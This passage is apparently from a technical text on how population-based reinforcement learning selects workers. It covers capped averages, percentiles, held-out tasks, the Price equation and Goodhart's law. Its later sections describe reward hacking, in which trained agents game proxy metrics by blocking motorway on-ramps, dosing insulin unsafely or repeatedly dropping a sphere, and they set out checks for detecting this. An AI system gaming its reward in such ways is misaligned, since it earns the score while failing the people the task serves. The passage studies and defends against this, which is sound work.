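Worker A is excellent at pinball and poor at the other three games, while worker B is fairly good at all four. A has the higher raw average because pinball awards more points than the other games. Normalising puts the games on one scale by expressing each score as a fraction of the distance from random play to human play. A still has the higher average, because its 500% in pinball makes up for 10% in each of the others. Capping each game at 100% removes that surplus and gives B the higher average.

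Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, used the capped average as the selection metric for agents that each learned 30 DeepMind Lab tasks at once. For task t, let s be the agent's score, r the score of random play and h the human score. The metric is

(1/N) Σₜ min[ 1, (sₜ − rₜ) / (hₜ − rₜ) ],

where N is the number of tasks. In one language task, random play scores −0.1 and humans 389.5. In a task about collecting objects, the figures are 0.1 and 10.0. In a raw average, the same relative improvement would have counted about 39 times as much in the language task.

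The final agent scored 593.1 in that language task, or 152% of the human level, but the metric caps this at 100%. It scored zero in two tasks, one of them a visual search, and scores above the human level in other tasks could not offset these zeros. Espeholt and colleagues also trained a single agent on 57 Atari games and reported its scores without a cap. Its mean score was 176.9% of the human level but its median was only 59.7%, because a few very high scores raised the mean.

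The DeepMind Lab population had 24 workers. After 5,000 episodes, a worker computed its capped average and compared it with that of another worker chosen at random. If the other worker's average was more than 5 percentage points higher, the first worker copied the other's weights and hyperparameters. No separate evaluation episodes appear in the description of this step, so selection almost certainly used scores from training.

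The best agent's reported score on the test tasks was 49.4% with population-based training and 46.5% with an ordinary hyperparameter search. Only two of the 30 tasks listed with test scores have names that mark them as test versions. The other 28 were probably the training tasks with new episodes, so the 49.4% is weak evidence of how well the agent performs on unfamiliar tasks.

A capped average also misses some differences in performance. A worker that falls from 150% to 100% of the human level keeps the same score, and one that scores 100% on half the tasks and zero on the rest ties with one that scores 50% on all of them.

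### Percentiles in XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) compared agents by percentiles instead of averages because they wanted agents that fail completely on as few tasks as possible. Their environment, XLand, generates 3D worlds with ramps and movable objects, as well as goals such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of another player's sight. A task combines a world, a goal for each player and policies for the other players.

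Training reward would not have worked as the selection metric here, because each worker trained on its own mixture of tasks. The thresholds for excluding tasks as too easy or too hard were hyperparameters that population-based training mutated. A worker whose thresholds let in easier tasks would have earned more reward without being more capable, just as a larger reward weight inflates a worker's return. Scoring every worker on the same selection set avoids this problem.

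There were too many games to collect human scores for each, so the researchers divided a worker's score by an estimate of the best score that the agents trained so far could achieve. They then calculated the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of the worker's normalised scores. A 10th percentile of 0.3 means that the worker scores at least 0.3 on about 90% of the tasks.

One worker could replace another only if it was at least as good at all three percentiles and better at one or more. The table shows three invented workers.

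| Worker | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

R can replace P or Q, but P and Q cannot replace each other because P has the better median and Q does better on its hardest tasks. The rule protects breadth but slows the spread of improvements, since many pairs of workers will not be comparable. Percentiles also do not show which tasks a worker fails, so a worker that forgets how to hide while learning to climb may have the same percentiles as before.

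Selection in XLand used held-out tasks. The selection set contained 2,900 combinations of world and game. The test set contained 1,678 others, each played with seven sets of fellow players, for 11,746 tasks. Stooke and colleagues excluded worlds and games from the selection set if they were too similar to those in the test set, and kept the training tasks separate from both. The fellow players in the test set appeared nowhere else, except for one that never moved and one that acted at random.

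The researchers trained five populations in succession, each learning partly from the best agent of the one before. They selected the first two on participation, the share of tasks on which a worker earned any reward. The resulting agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but its 10th percentile was 23%. By the fifth population, after selection on percentiles, participation was 95% and the 10th percentile was 82%. The training reward also changed at the same time, from one that encouraged exploration to the ordinary task reward, so the percentile metric may not explain all of the improvement.

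In a separate experiment, replacing population-based training with eight fixed settings reduced the best agent's performance by about 20%. This supports the method as a whole, but there was no comparison population that used a plain average as its selection metric.

Stooke and colleagues do not specify which task set they used to pick the best agent from each population. If they used the test set, it influenced training four times. That would weaken the test results slightly, though a selection set is used far more often.

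### The Doom duel

Opponents can be held out in the same way as maps. In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained two populations of eight agents for one-on-one matches in the shooter game Doom, one against the game's scripted bots and the other against its own members. They then took the highest-scoring agent from each population and had the two play 100 matches. The self-play agent won 78, lost 3 and tied 19.

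Before the duel, the agent trained against bots had looked very strong, winning every match against the bots at their highest difficulty with an average score of 34.7 to 3.6. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to a single type of opponent. The duel was fair in that neither agent had trained against the other's population.

However, the two populations differed in their selection metric as well as their opponents. The self-play population selected on wins, while the population trained against bots selected on kills because its agents soon won every match and could no longer be ranked by win rate. Like Quake's points in Capture the Flag, kill counts can favour agents that neglect defence. The 78 wins therefore do not show how much of the advantage came from varied opponents and how much from selecting on wins.

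Separating the two effects would take at least one more population, such as one trained in self-play but selected on kills. If all the workers beat their training opponents, a designer could also select on results against stronger held-out opponents, so that wins would again distinguish between workers.

### What held-out selection costs

Held-out evaluation needs episodes that no agent trains on. If each Capture the Flag worker had played 500 evaluation matches at each of 100 comparisons, these 50,000 matches would have added 11% to its 450,000 training matches. Computation would have increased by less than 11%, because evaluation involves no gradient steps. Xu and colleagues ran evaluation on the same processors as training, which slowed training.

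Holding out tasks for selection leaves fewer for training, which can matter more when tasks are scarce. In AppWorld, Xu and colleagues had 145 tasks for training and selection and reserved 55 (38%) for selection. Generated environments avoid this loss, so the Capture the Flag researchers could easily set aside ten outdoor maps.

A harder problem is that a held-out set may not test the intended skill. What it tests depends on what the designer kept back.

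| Held out | What a high score suggests | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | The worker does not rely on particular starting positions | New maps and goals, and faults in the simulator or the scoring |
| Maps | The worker can find its way in new places | New goals and rules |
| Families of tasks | Skills carry over to new goals | Tasks unlike any in the collection |
| Opponents | The worker's strategy works against unfamiliar play | Opponents trained to exploit it |

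Even an entirely new task can have a scoring rule that rewards the wrong behaviour. In one of XLand's hand-made test tasks, an agent had to stop a sphere from rolling down a slope. It earned reward whenever the sphere was neither on the bottom floor nor in its hands. An agent from the fourth population kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, earning reward while it was in the air. An agent from the fifth threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, which is closer to what the designers had in mind.

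The number of held-out tasks matters too. In simulated experiments, *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used two, three or four of six environments to choose hyperparameters and then measured performance on all six. The conclusions varied noticeably less with three environments than with two. Because all six included the environments used for choosing, results on entirely new ones might have varied more.

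The test set also becomes less reliable if the designer uses it to make choices. If a designer sees a poor test result, changes the reward and trains again, the test result has influenced the new design. The designer can then move the old test tasks into the selection set and build a new test set, if more tasks are available. The same problem arises if the designer tests all 30 final workers and reports the highest score, because that score will partly reflect how well the worker's behaviour happens to suit the test tasks. The designer can avoid this by choosing one worker by its selection score and testing only that worker.

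## Telling whether the metric is being gamed, and what to do about it

Held-out evaluation brings the selection metric closer to the intended skill, but the two still differ, so a designer still has to find out how much of a rise in score comes from greater skill. For a single round of copying, the designer can calculate this with an equation from evolutionary biology.

### What one round of copying does to skill

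Let S be a worker's intended skill, and let w be the number of places that the worker and its copies fill after a round of copying. The population size is fixed, so w averages 1. Mean skill was the average of S before the round and is the average of wS afterwards. The difference is the covariance of w and S, which is positive if skilled workers leave more copies. Training then changes the skill of each worker's descendants by an average of ΔS. From one comparison to the next, the total change is

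Δ(mean S) = Cov(w, S) + E[w ΔS].

This is the Price equation, which George Price derived for genetics in the early 1970s. *Price's equation made clear* describes the first term as selection, the change due to shifting frequencies, and the second as everything else. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) applies the same split to evolutionary algorithms. In population-based training, copying contributes to the first term, while gradient steps and hyperparameter changes contribute to the second.

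The copying rule has no access to S and uses only the selection metric M. If average skill rises or falls in a straight line with M, then

Cov(w, S) = [Cov(S, M) / Var(M)] × Cov(w, M).

The last factor is the rise in the mean metric, so the fraction in brackets is the skill gained per point of metric.

Suppose the metric is M = S + G, where S is skill and G is whatever raises M without adding skill, such as an inflated reward weight or a trick that works only in the simulator. The designer keeps the top quarter of workers by M and fills the population with copies of them. If M is normally distributed, the top quarter averages about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The table covers two populations.

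| | S and G independent | S and G opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Var(S) | 1 | 1 |
| Var(G) | 1 | 4 |
| Cov(S, G) | 0 | −1.5 |
| Var(M) = Var(S) + Var(G) + 2 Cov(S, G) | 2 | 2 |
| Cov(S, M) = Var(S) + Cov(S, G) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Skill gained per point of metric | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Change in mean M | +1.80 | +1.80 |
| Change in mean S | +0.90 | −0.45 |
| Change in mean G | +0.90 | +2.25 |

The metric M rises by 1.27 × √2 = 1.80 in both populations, so a designer who logs only M cannot tell them apart. In the first, half of the rise comes from skill. In the second, skill falls because the workers best at raising G tend to be less skilled. This can happen when raising G takes time away from skilled play, as when a footballer that is always sprinting seldom stops to shoot.

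Under the milder rule, in which the bottom 20% of agents copy the top 20%, the mean metric moves by 0.56 standard deviations instead of 1.27. Skill changes by +0.40 or −0.20, but the change in skill per point of metric stays the same.

A rise in M when workers are copied is not evidence that M is a good metric. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation to show that without mutation, mean fitness can only rise until the fittest type present has taken over. The same is true of any fixed score used to choose which workers are copied, whatever it measures.

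### Why gaming tends to come late

The calculation covers only one round. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) points out that the equation does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds, because the variances and covariances change as selection proceeds.

The share of the metric's gain that comes from G tends to grow when skill levels off. If most workers already play about as well as they can, they differ little in S, so selection can do little to raise skill. In the independent case, if the variance of S shrinks from 1 to 0.1 while that of G stays at 1, the metric still rises by 1.33 in a round, but only 0.12 of that is skill. Although G is no easier to raise than before, its share of the gain has grown from 50% to 91%.

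Skill can also start to fall while the correlation between S and G stays the same. Suppose that correlation is −0.4 and G has a standard deviation of 1. Cov(S, M) is then positive when the standard deviation of S is above 0.4 and negative when it is below. If the standard deviation of S drops below 0.4 during a run, selecting on M goes from raising skill to lowering it.

Training between selections can hide the harm done by a gamed metric. If copying lowers mean skill by 0.45 and the next stretch of training raises it by 1, the designer sees skill rise by 0.55 and has no reason to suspect the metric. Skill can also fall during training because the training objective is wrong, even when the metric is right. Borghi and colleagues ran 100 workers on a toy problem in which each worker's loss had its minimum slightly away from the true optimum. The median fitness jumped at each round of copying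 and then declined over the following 50 training steps, because the gradient steps pulled the workers towards the wrong target.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. In the paper's basic model, a single decision-maker cannot observe the goal and accepts only states whose metric exceeds a threshold.

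- **Regressional:** the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high values also selects for noise. This is the independent case in the table, and no imperfect metric avoids it.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. The simulated cheetahs are an example, since speed was a fair measure of running until the workers learned to cartwheel.
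- **Causal:** an intervention changes the metric without changing the goal in the same way. In the navigation search, a larger waypoint radius would have raised the success rate without improving the driving.
- **Adversarial:** other agents with goals of their own exploit the metric. This fits population-based training only loosely, because workers can game a metric without having any aim concerning it.

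How much harm selection does depends on how extreme G can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between goal and measure changes as optimisation continues. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare.

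Even a rare error in the metric can cancel the benefit of selection if the error is large enough. Suppose a population has 100 workers, skill has a standard deviation of 1, and the metric is exact for 99 of them. The last worker has average skill but has found an exploit that gives it by far the highest score. If the designer keeps the top quarter, mean skill still rises by about 1.2, because 24 of the 25 survivors were selected for their skill. If the designer keeps only the top worker, mean skill does not rise, whereas it would have risen by about 2.5 without the exploit.

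### Definitions of reward hacking

Researchers in reinforcement learning call a related failure reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, improving a policy on one reward can never make it worse on the other.

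Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never gives a higher score to a choice of rooms that is worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

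Such safe simplifications exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour. None exist if the set has volume, meaning that a policy can shift its action probabilities slightly in every direction. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so for two different weightings, some small shift will usually raise one sum and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only exceptions are a reward that is the same for every policy and two rewards that rank all policies identically.

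Both results apply to population-based training. A round of copying compares a finite set of workers, so a simple metric may rank all of them safely. But the gradient steps that follow can move each network in many directions, and the guarantee does not cover the resulting policies.

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so they don't cover an Elo rating against opponents that keep learning. The definition of hackability is very strict, because a single misordered pair of policies makes two rewards hackable even if training would never produce that pair. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

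Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the earlier one.

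In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic on a motorway. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The definition depends on having a sensible base policy. It also misses some gaming of the metric, because it does not count a policy that still performs better than the base policy but wastes effort on the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure correlation across the situations that one policy encounters, while Cov(S, M) in the Price equation compares workers, so a metric could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

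Borghi and colleagues' analysis of population training concerns the hyperparameters h. It assumes a very large population and enough training between selections for the weights θ to settle into a stable distribution μ(θ | h) for each h. Selection then acts on an effective fitness,

F̄(h) = log ∫ exp(F(θ, h)) μ(θ | h) dθ.

Their convergence theorem also assumes that F̄ has a single best h, that F̄ falls away regularly from that point, and that the initial population covers that point. With strong enough selection, the population's mean h then approaches the best value. The theorem has no separate term for intended skill, so if F is flawed, stronger selection moves the population closer to the flawed metric's optimum.

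The exponential also favours settings that occasionally lead to an exploit. Suppose one setting always produces workers with a fitness of 2, while another produces workers with a fitness of 0 nine times out of ten and an exploit that scores 10 otherwise. The second has a lower average fitness, 1, but its effective fitness is log(0.9 + 0.1 × e¹⁰) = 7.7, compared with 2 for the first. Selecting only by rank limits this advantage, because the top worker gets no extra copies for being far ahead.

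### Four checks during a run

**The designer should log a second measure that never affects selection.** This could be matches won if the population is selected on shaped reward, or flags captured on an empty map if it is selected on wins. The designer should record this measure for every worker just before each round of copying, then count how many places in the population that worker and its copies fill after the round. The table shows one round in which the weakest of four workers copies the strongest.

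| Worker | Metric | Second measure | Places after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| **Mean before copying** | **7.00** | **7.00** | |
| **Mean after copying** | **8.75** | **6.75** | |

Copying raised the metric by 1.75 and lowered the second measure by 0.25. If the second measure has risen to 7.30 by the next comparison, training added 0.55, but a plot of the mean would show only the net gain of 0.30 and hide the loss from copying. One round with four workers is too little evidence to draw a conclusion, but if the changes from copying add up to a loss over many rounds, selection is lowering the second measure.

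Frequent logging matters because true reward can fall abruptly. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which true and proxy reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The second measure also needs different weaknesses from the metric, so distance travelled would not work for the cartwheeling cheetahs.

**Matches against frozen old workers can show whether a population is improving.** An improving population should beat its saved ancestors, while one that is cycling through strategies will lose to some of them, as AlphaStar's self-play agent did. Frozen workers are also useful in tasks without opponents. A frozen worker cannot learn, so if its score under the current metric differs from its score a month ago by more than chance, the metric has changed, perhaps because of an altered reward weight, an easier curriculum or a new version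 of the simulator. Comparing old and new workers cannot reveal a weakness they share.

**Training an exploiter** can expose a flaw in the metric before the population finds it. In a competitive game, the exploiter can be an adversary like those that defeated KataGo. For a task without opponents, a designer can train a throwaway agent directly on the selection metric and look at what it does. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, a policy trained on the proxy without restraint earned less true reward than the base policy. But if the metric gives feedback so rarely that the throwaway agent learns nothing, the run is no evidence that the metric is sound.

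Useful **behaviour statistics** to inspect include top speed, time spent standing still, distance from teammates and how often each scoring event occurs. A sharp rise in the metric together with a jump in one of these is a good reason to watch recordings.

Gaming may not show up in statistics on actions alone. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that prioritized cutting the cost of insulin. The resulting policy chose doses similar to the base policy's and only slightly lower on average, but the small differences added up and took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Recording the states the policy reached would have revealed this. To measure such shifts automatically, the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's. A large shift does not show that anything is wrong, because a worker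 that discovers a better strategy will also reach new states.

### Rerunning without selection

The remaining check is whether selecting on the metric improved skill at all, which requires two more versions of the run. In one, workers never copy each other but still change their hyperparameters on the usual schedule. In the other, workers copy as often as before, but the program randomly picks which ones copy and which they copy from. With random copying, w has no systematic relation to skill, so the first term of the Price equation averages zero.

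| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Selection beats random copying on the metric and on the second measure | The metric picks out skilled workers |
| Selection beats random copying on the metric alone | The extra score comes from gaming |
| Random copying beats selection on the second measure | Selecting on the metric does harm |
| All three versions do equally well on both | Selection is unnecessary |

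The designer must choose the final worker in the same way in all three versions, because picking the best of 30 at the end is also selection. Each version needs several runs, since workers that share an ancestor are not independent evidence. This check therefore needs more compute than the others, and few studies include it.

Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, show why such controls are useful. They trained agents on sequences of changing tasks without telling them when the task changed. Population-based training used eight learners that took turns and together made as many updates as a single ordinary learner. After every ten updates per learner, the worst fifth copied the weights of the best fifth, while the hyperparameters stayed fixed. Population-based training was the best reinforcement-learning method in eight of 18 settings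 when scored on how well agents learned each task minus how much they later forgot.

The result may have come from fewer updates rather than from selection. Each of the eight learners had made only an eighth of the usual updates, so the researchers tested this by training a single learner with that smaller number. The table shows results on three small control tasks in which each change shifted the agent's observations. A score of 0 corresponds to an untrained network and 1 to the best learning score among the methods compared. "Kept" is the score on a task after training on the next one.

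| Method | Acrobot: learned | Acrobot: kept | MountainCar: learned | MountainCar: kept | CartPole: learned | CartPole: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single learner, all updates | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Single learner, updates cut to an eighth | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Population-based training | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

The single learner with fewer updates performs about as well as the population. Networks trained for a long time on changing tasks gradually lose their ability to learn new ones, and fewer updates delay that loss. Nisioti and colleagues conclude that "selection is not needed" to explain the population's advantage.

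The control was a single learner rather than a population without copying, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of copying. On MountainCar, the population stays ahead by 0.12 in learning and 0.08 in retention, and selection may account for some of that lead. No hyperparameters changed, so the result applies only to copying weights.

### Selecting on several metrics at once

A designer who has two imperfect metrics can use both. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) ranks workers by domination. One worker dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. XLand compared its percentiles the same way. Workers that no other worker dominates form the first front. Removing them and repeating the procedure gives the second front, and so on.

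Within a front, the worker with the highest value on the first metric ranks first. Each later place goes to the worker farthest from those already ranked, which keeps the population spread across different trade-offs. The bottom quarter then copies random members of the top quarter.

Dushatskiy and colleagues tested the method, MO-PBT, with populations of 32 image and data classifiers. Ordinary population-based training made most of the classifiers inaccurate when it selected on fairness alone, and they did poorly on deliberately misleading images when it selected on accuracy alone. MO-PBT found a better range of trade-offs on every task, and also beat versions that merged the metrics into one number. The researchers trained classifiers rather than agents and scored the methods on the same metrics they selected on, so the study does not test whether domination prevents gaming.

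Pareto selection, which uses domination to rank workers, does not remove a worker that games one of the metrics. In the four-worker example, A has the highest metric and the lowest second measure. No other worker dominates it, so it belongs to the first front with B and C. If the metric comes first in the ranking, the order is A, C, B, D, and D copies A, as it did under selection on the metric alone. In a larger population, the top quarter would also include workers like C, so skilled alternatives would remain alongside the exploit.

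The method has other drawbacks. Larger populations brought bigger gains with three metrics than with two, because the workers have to cover more kinds of trade-off. The designer still has to choose one worker from the set at the end of the run. Once the second measure influences copying, the designer also needs a third as an independent check.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard on the second measure excludes A directly. If a worker must score at least 7 on that measure to be copied, D copies B instead of A. The mean metric then rises to 8.25 rather than 8.75, and the mean of the second measure stays at 7.00 rather than falling.

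Standards suit failures that a designer can describe in advance, such as impossible speeds in a simulator or excessive force on a robot's joints. They don't catch exploits that nobody anticipated. Selection also doesn't reward exceeding the minimum, so a population may settle just above it. If no worker meets the standards early in training, the designer can rank workers by how far they fall short until some pass.

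Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints in reinforcement learning merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and their weights. This objection is weaker for a single clear limit than for a long list of competing standards.

### Changing the evaluation set

New mazes, seeds or opponents help when G comes from the particular material in the selection set. Suppose all of G comes from that material in the independent case. The selected workers then score 1.80 points above the old average on the old set, but only 0.90 above it on a new set of equal difficulty, because the other 0.90 applied only to the old mazes. The drop estimates how much of the last gain was specific to the selection set.

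Such advantages waste part of each round's selection even if the set changes before every round. A flaw in the scoring formula or the simulator causes no drop in scores on a new set, because it affects every set. To compare scores across rounds, the designer can have a few frozen workers play every set.

### Weaker selection

Designers can also weaken selection by copying fewer workers, comparing them less often or stopping earlier. If skill varies linearly with the metric, this changes only how fast skill rises or falls. Weaker selection then proportionally reduces the skill gained from a good metric and only delays the harm from a bad one.

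It is more useful against rare exploits. In the earlier example of 100 workers with one exploiter, if the top quarter fills the whole population each round, the number of exploiters grows from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and 100 in four rounds. If the bottom fifth copies the top fifth instead, this takes about nine rounds. The designer has more than twice as long to notice, but the exploit still takes over if nobody intervenes.

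Laidlaw and colleagues give a more formal argument for restraint. They prove a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the base policy in true reward:

improvement in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ improvement in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy, r is the correlation between proxy and true reward, and χ² measures how much the new policy's situations differ from the base policy's. The bound applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does. With r = 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 1.5, a shift of χ² = 4 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.375. At χ² = 9, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward could have fallen despite the same proxy improvement.

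They therefore subtracted a penalty for this shift from the proxy during training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy only | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
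| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Restrained optimisation beat both the base policy and unrestrained optimisation in every case. However, these results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each environment, and a designer usually cannot measure true reward. The experiments also trained single policies by gradient steps, not populations.

That difference matters when weaker selection is the only safeguard. If the training reward has the same flaw as the selection metric, gradient steps can lead every worker to the exploit without any copying, and only a change to the training itself would prevent this. A penalty for leaving familiar situations also discourages workers from finding good strategies that the base policy never tried.
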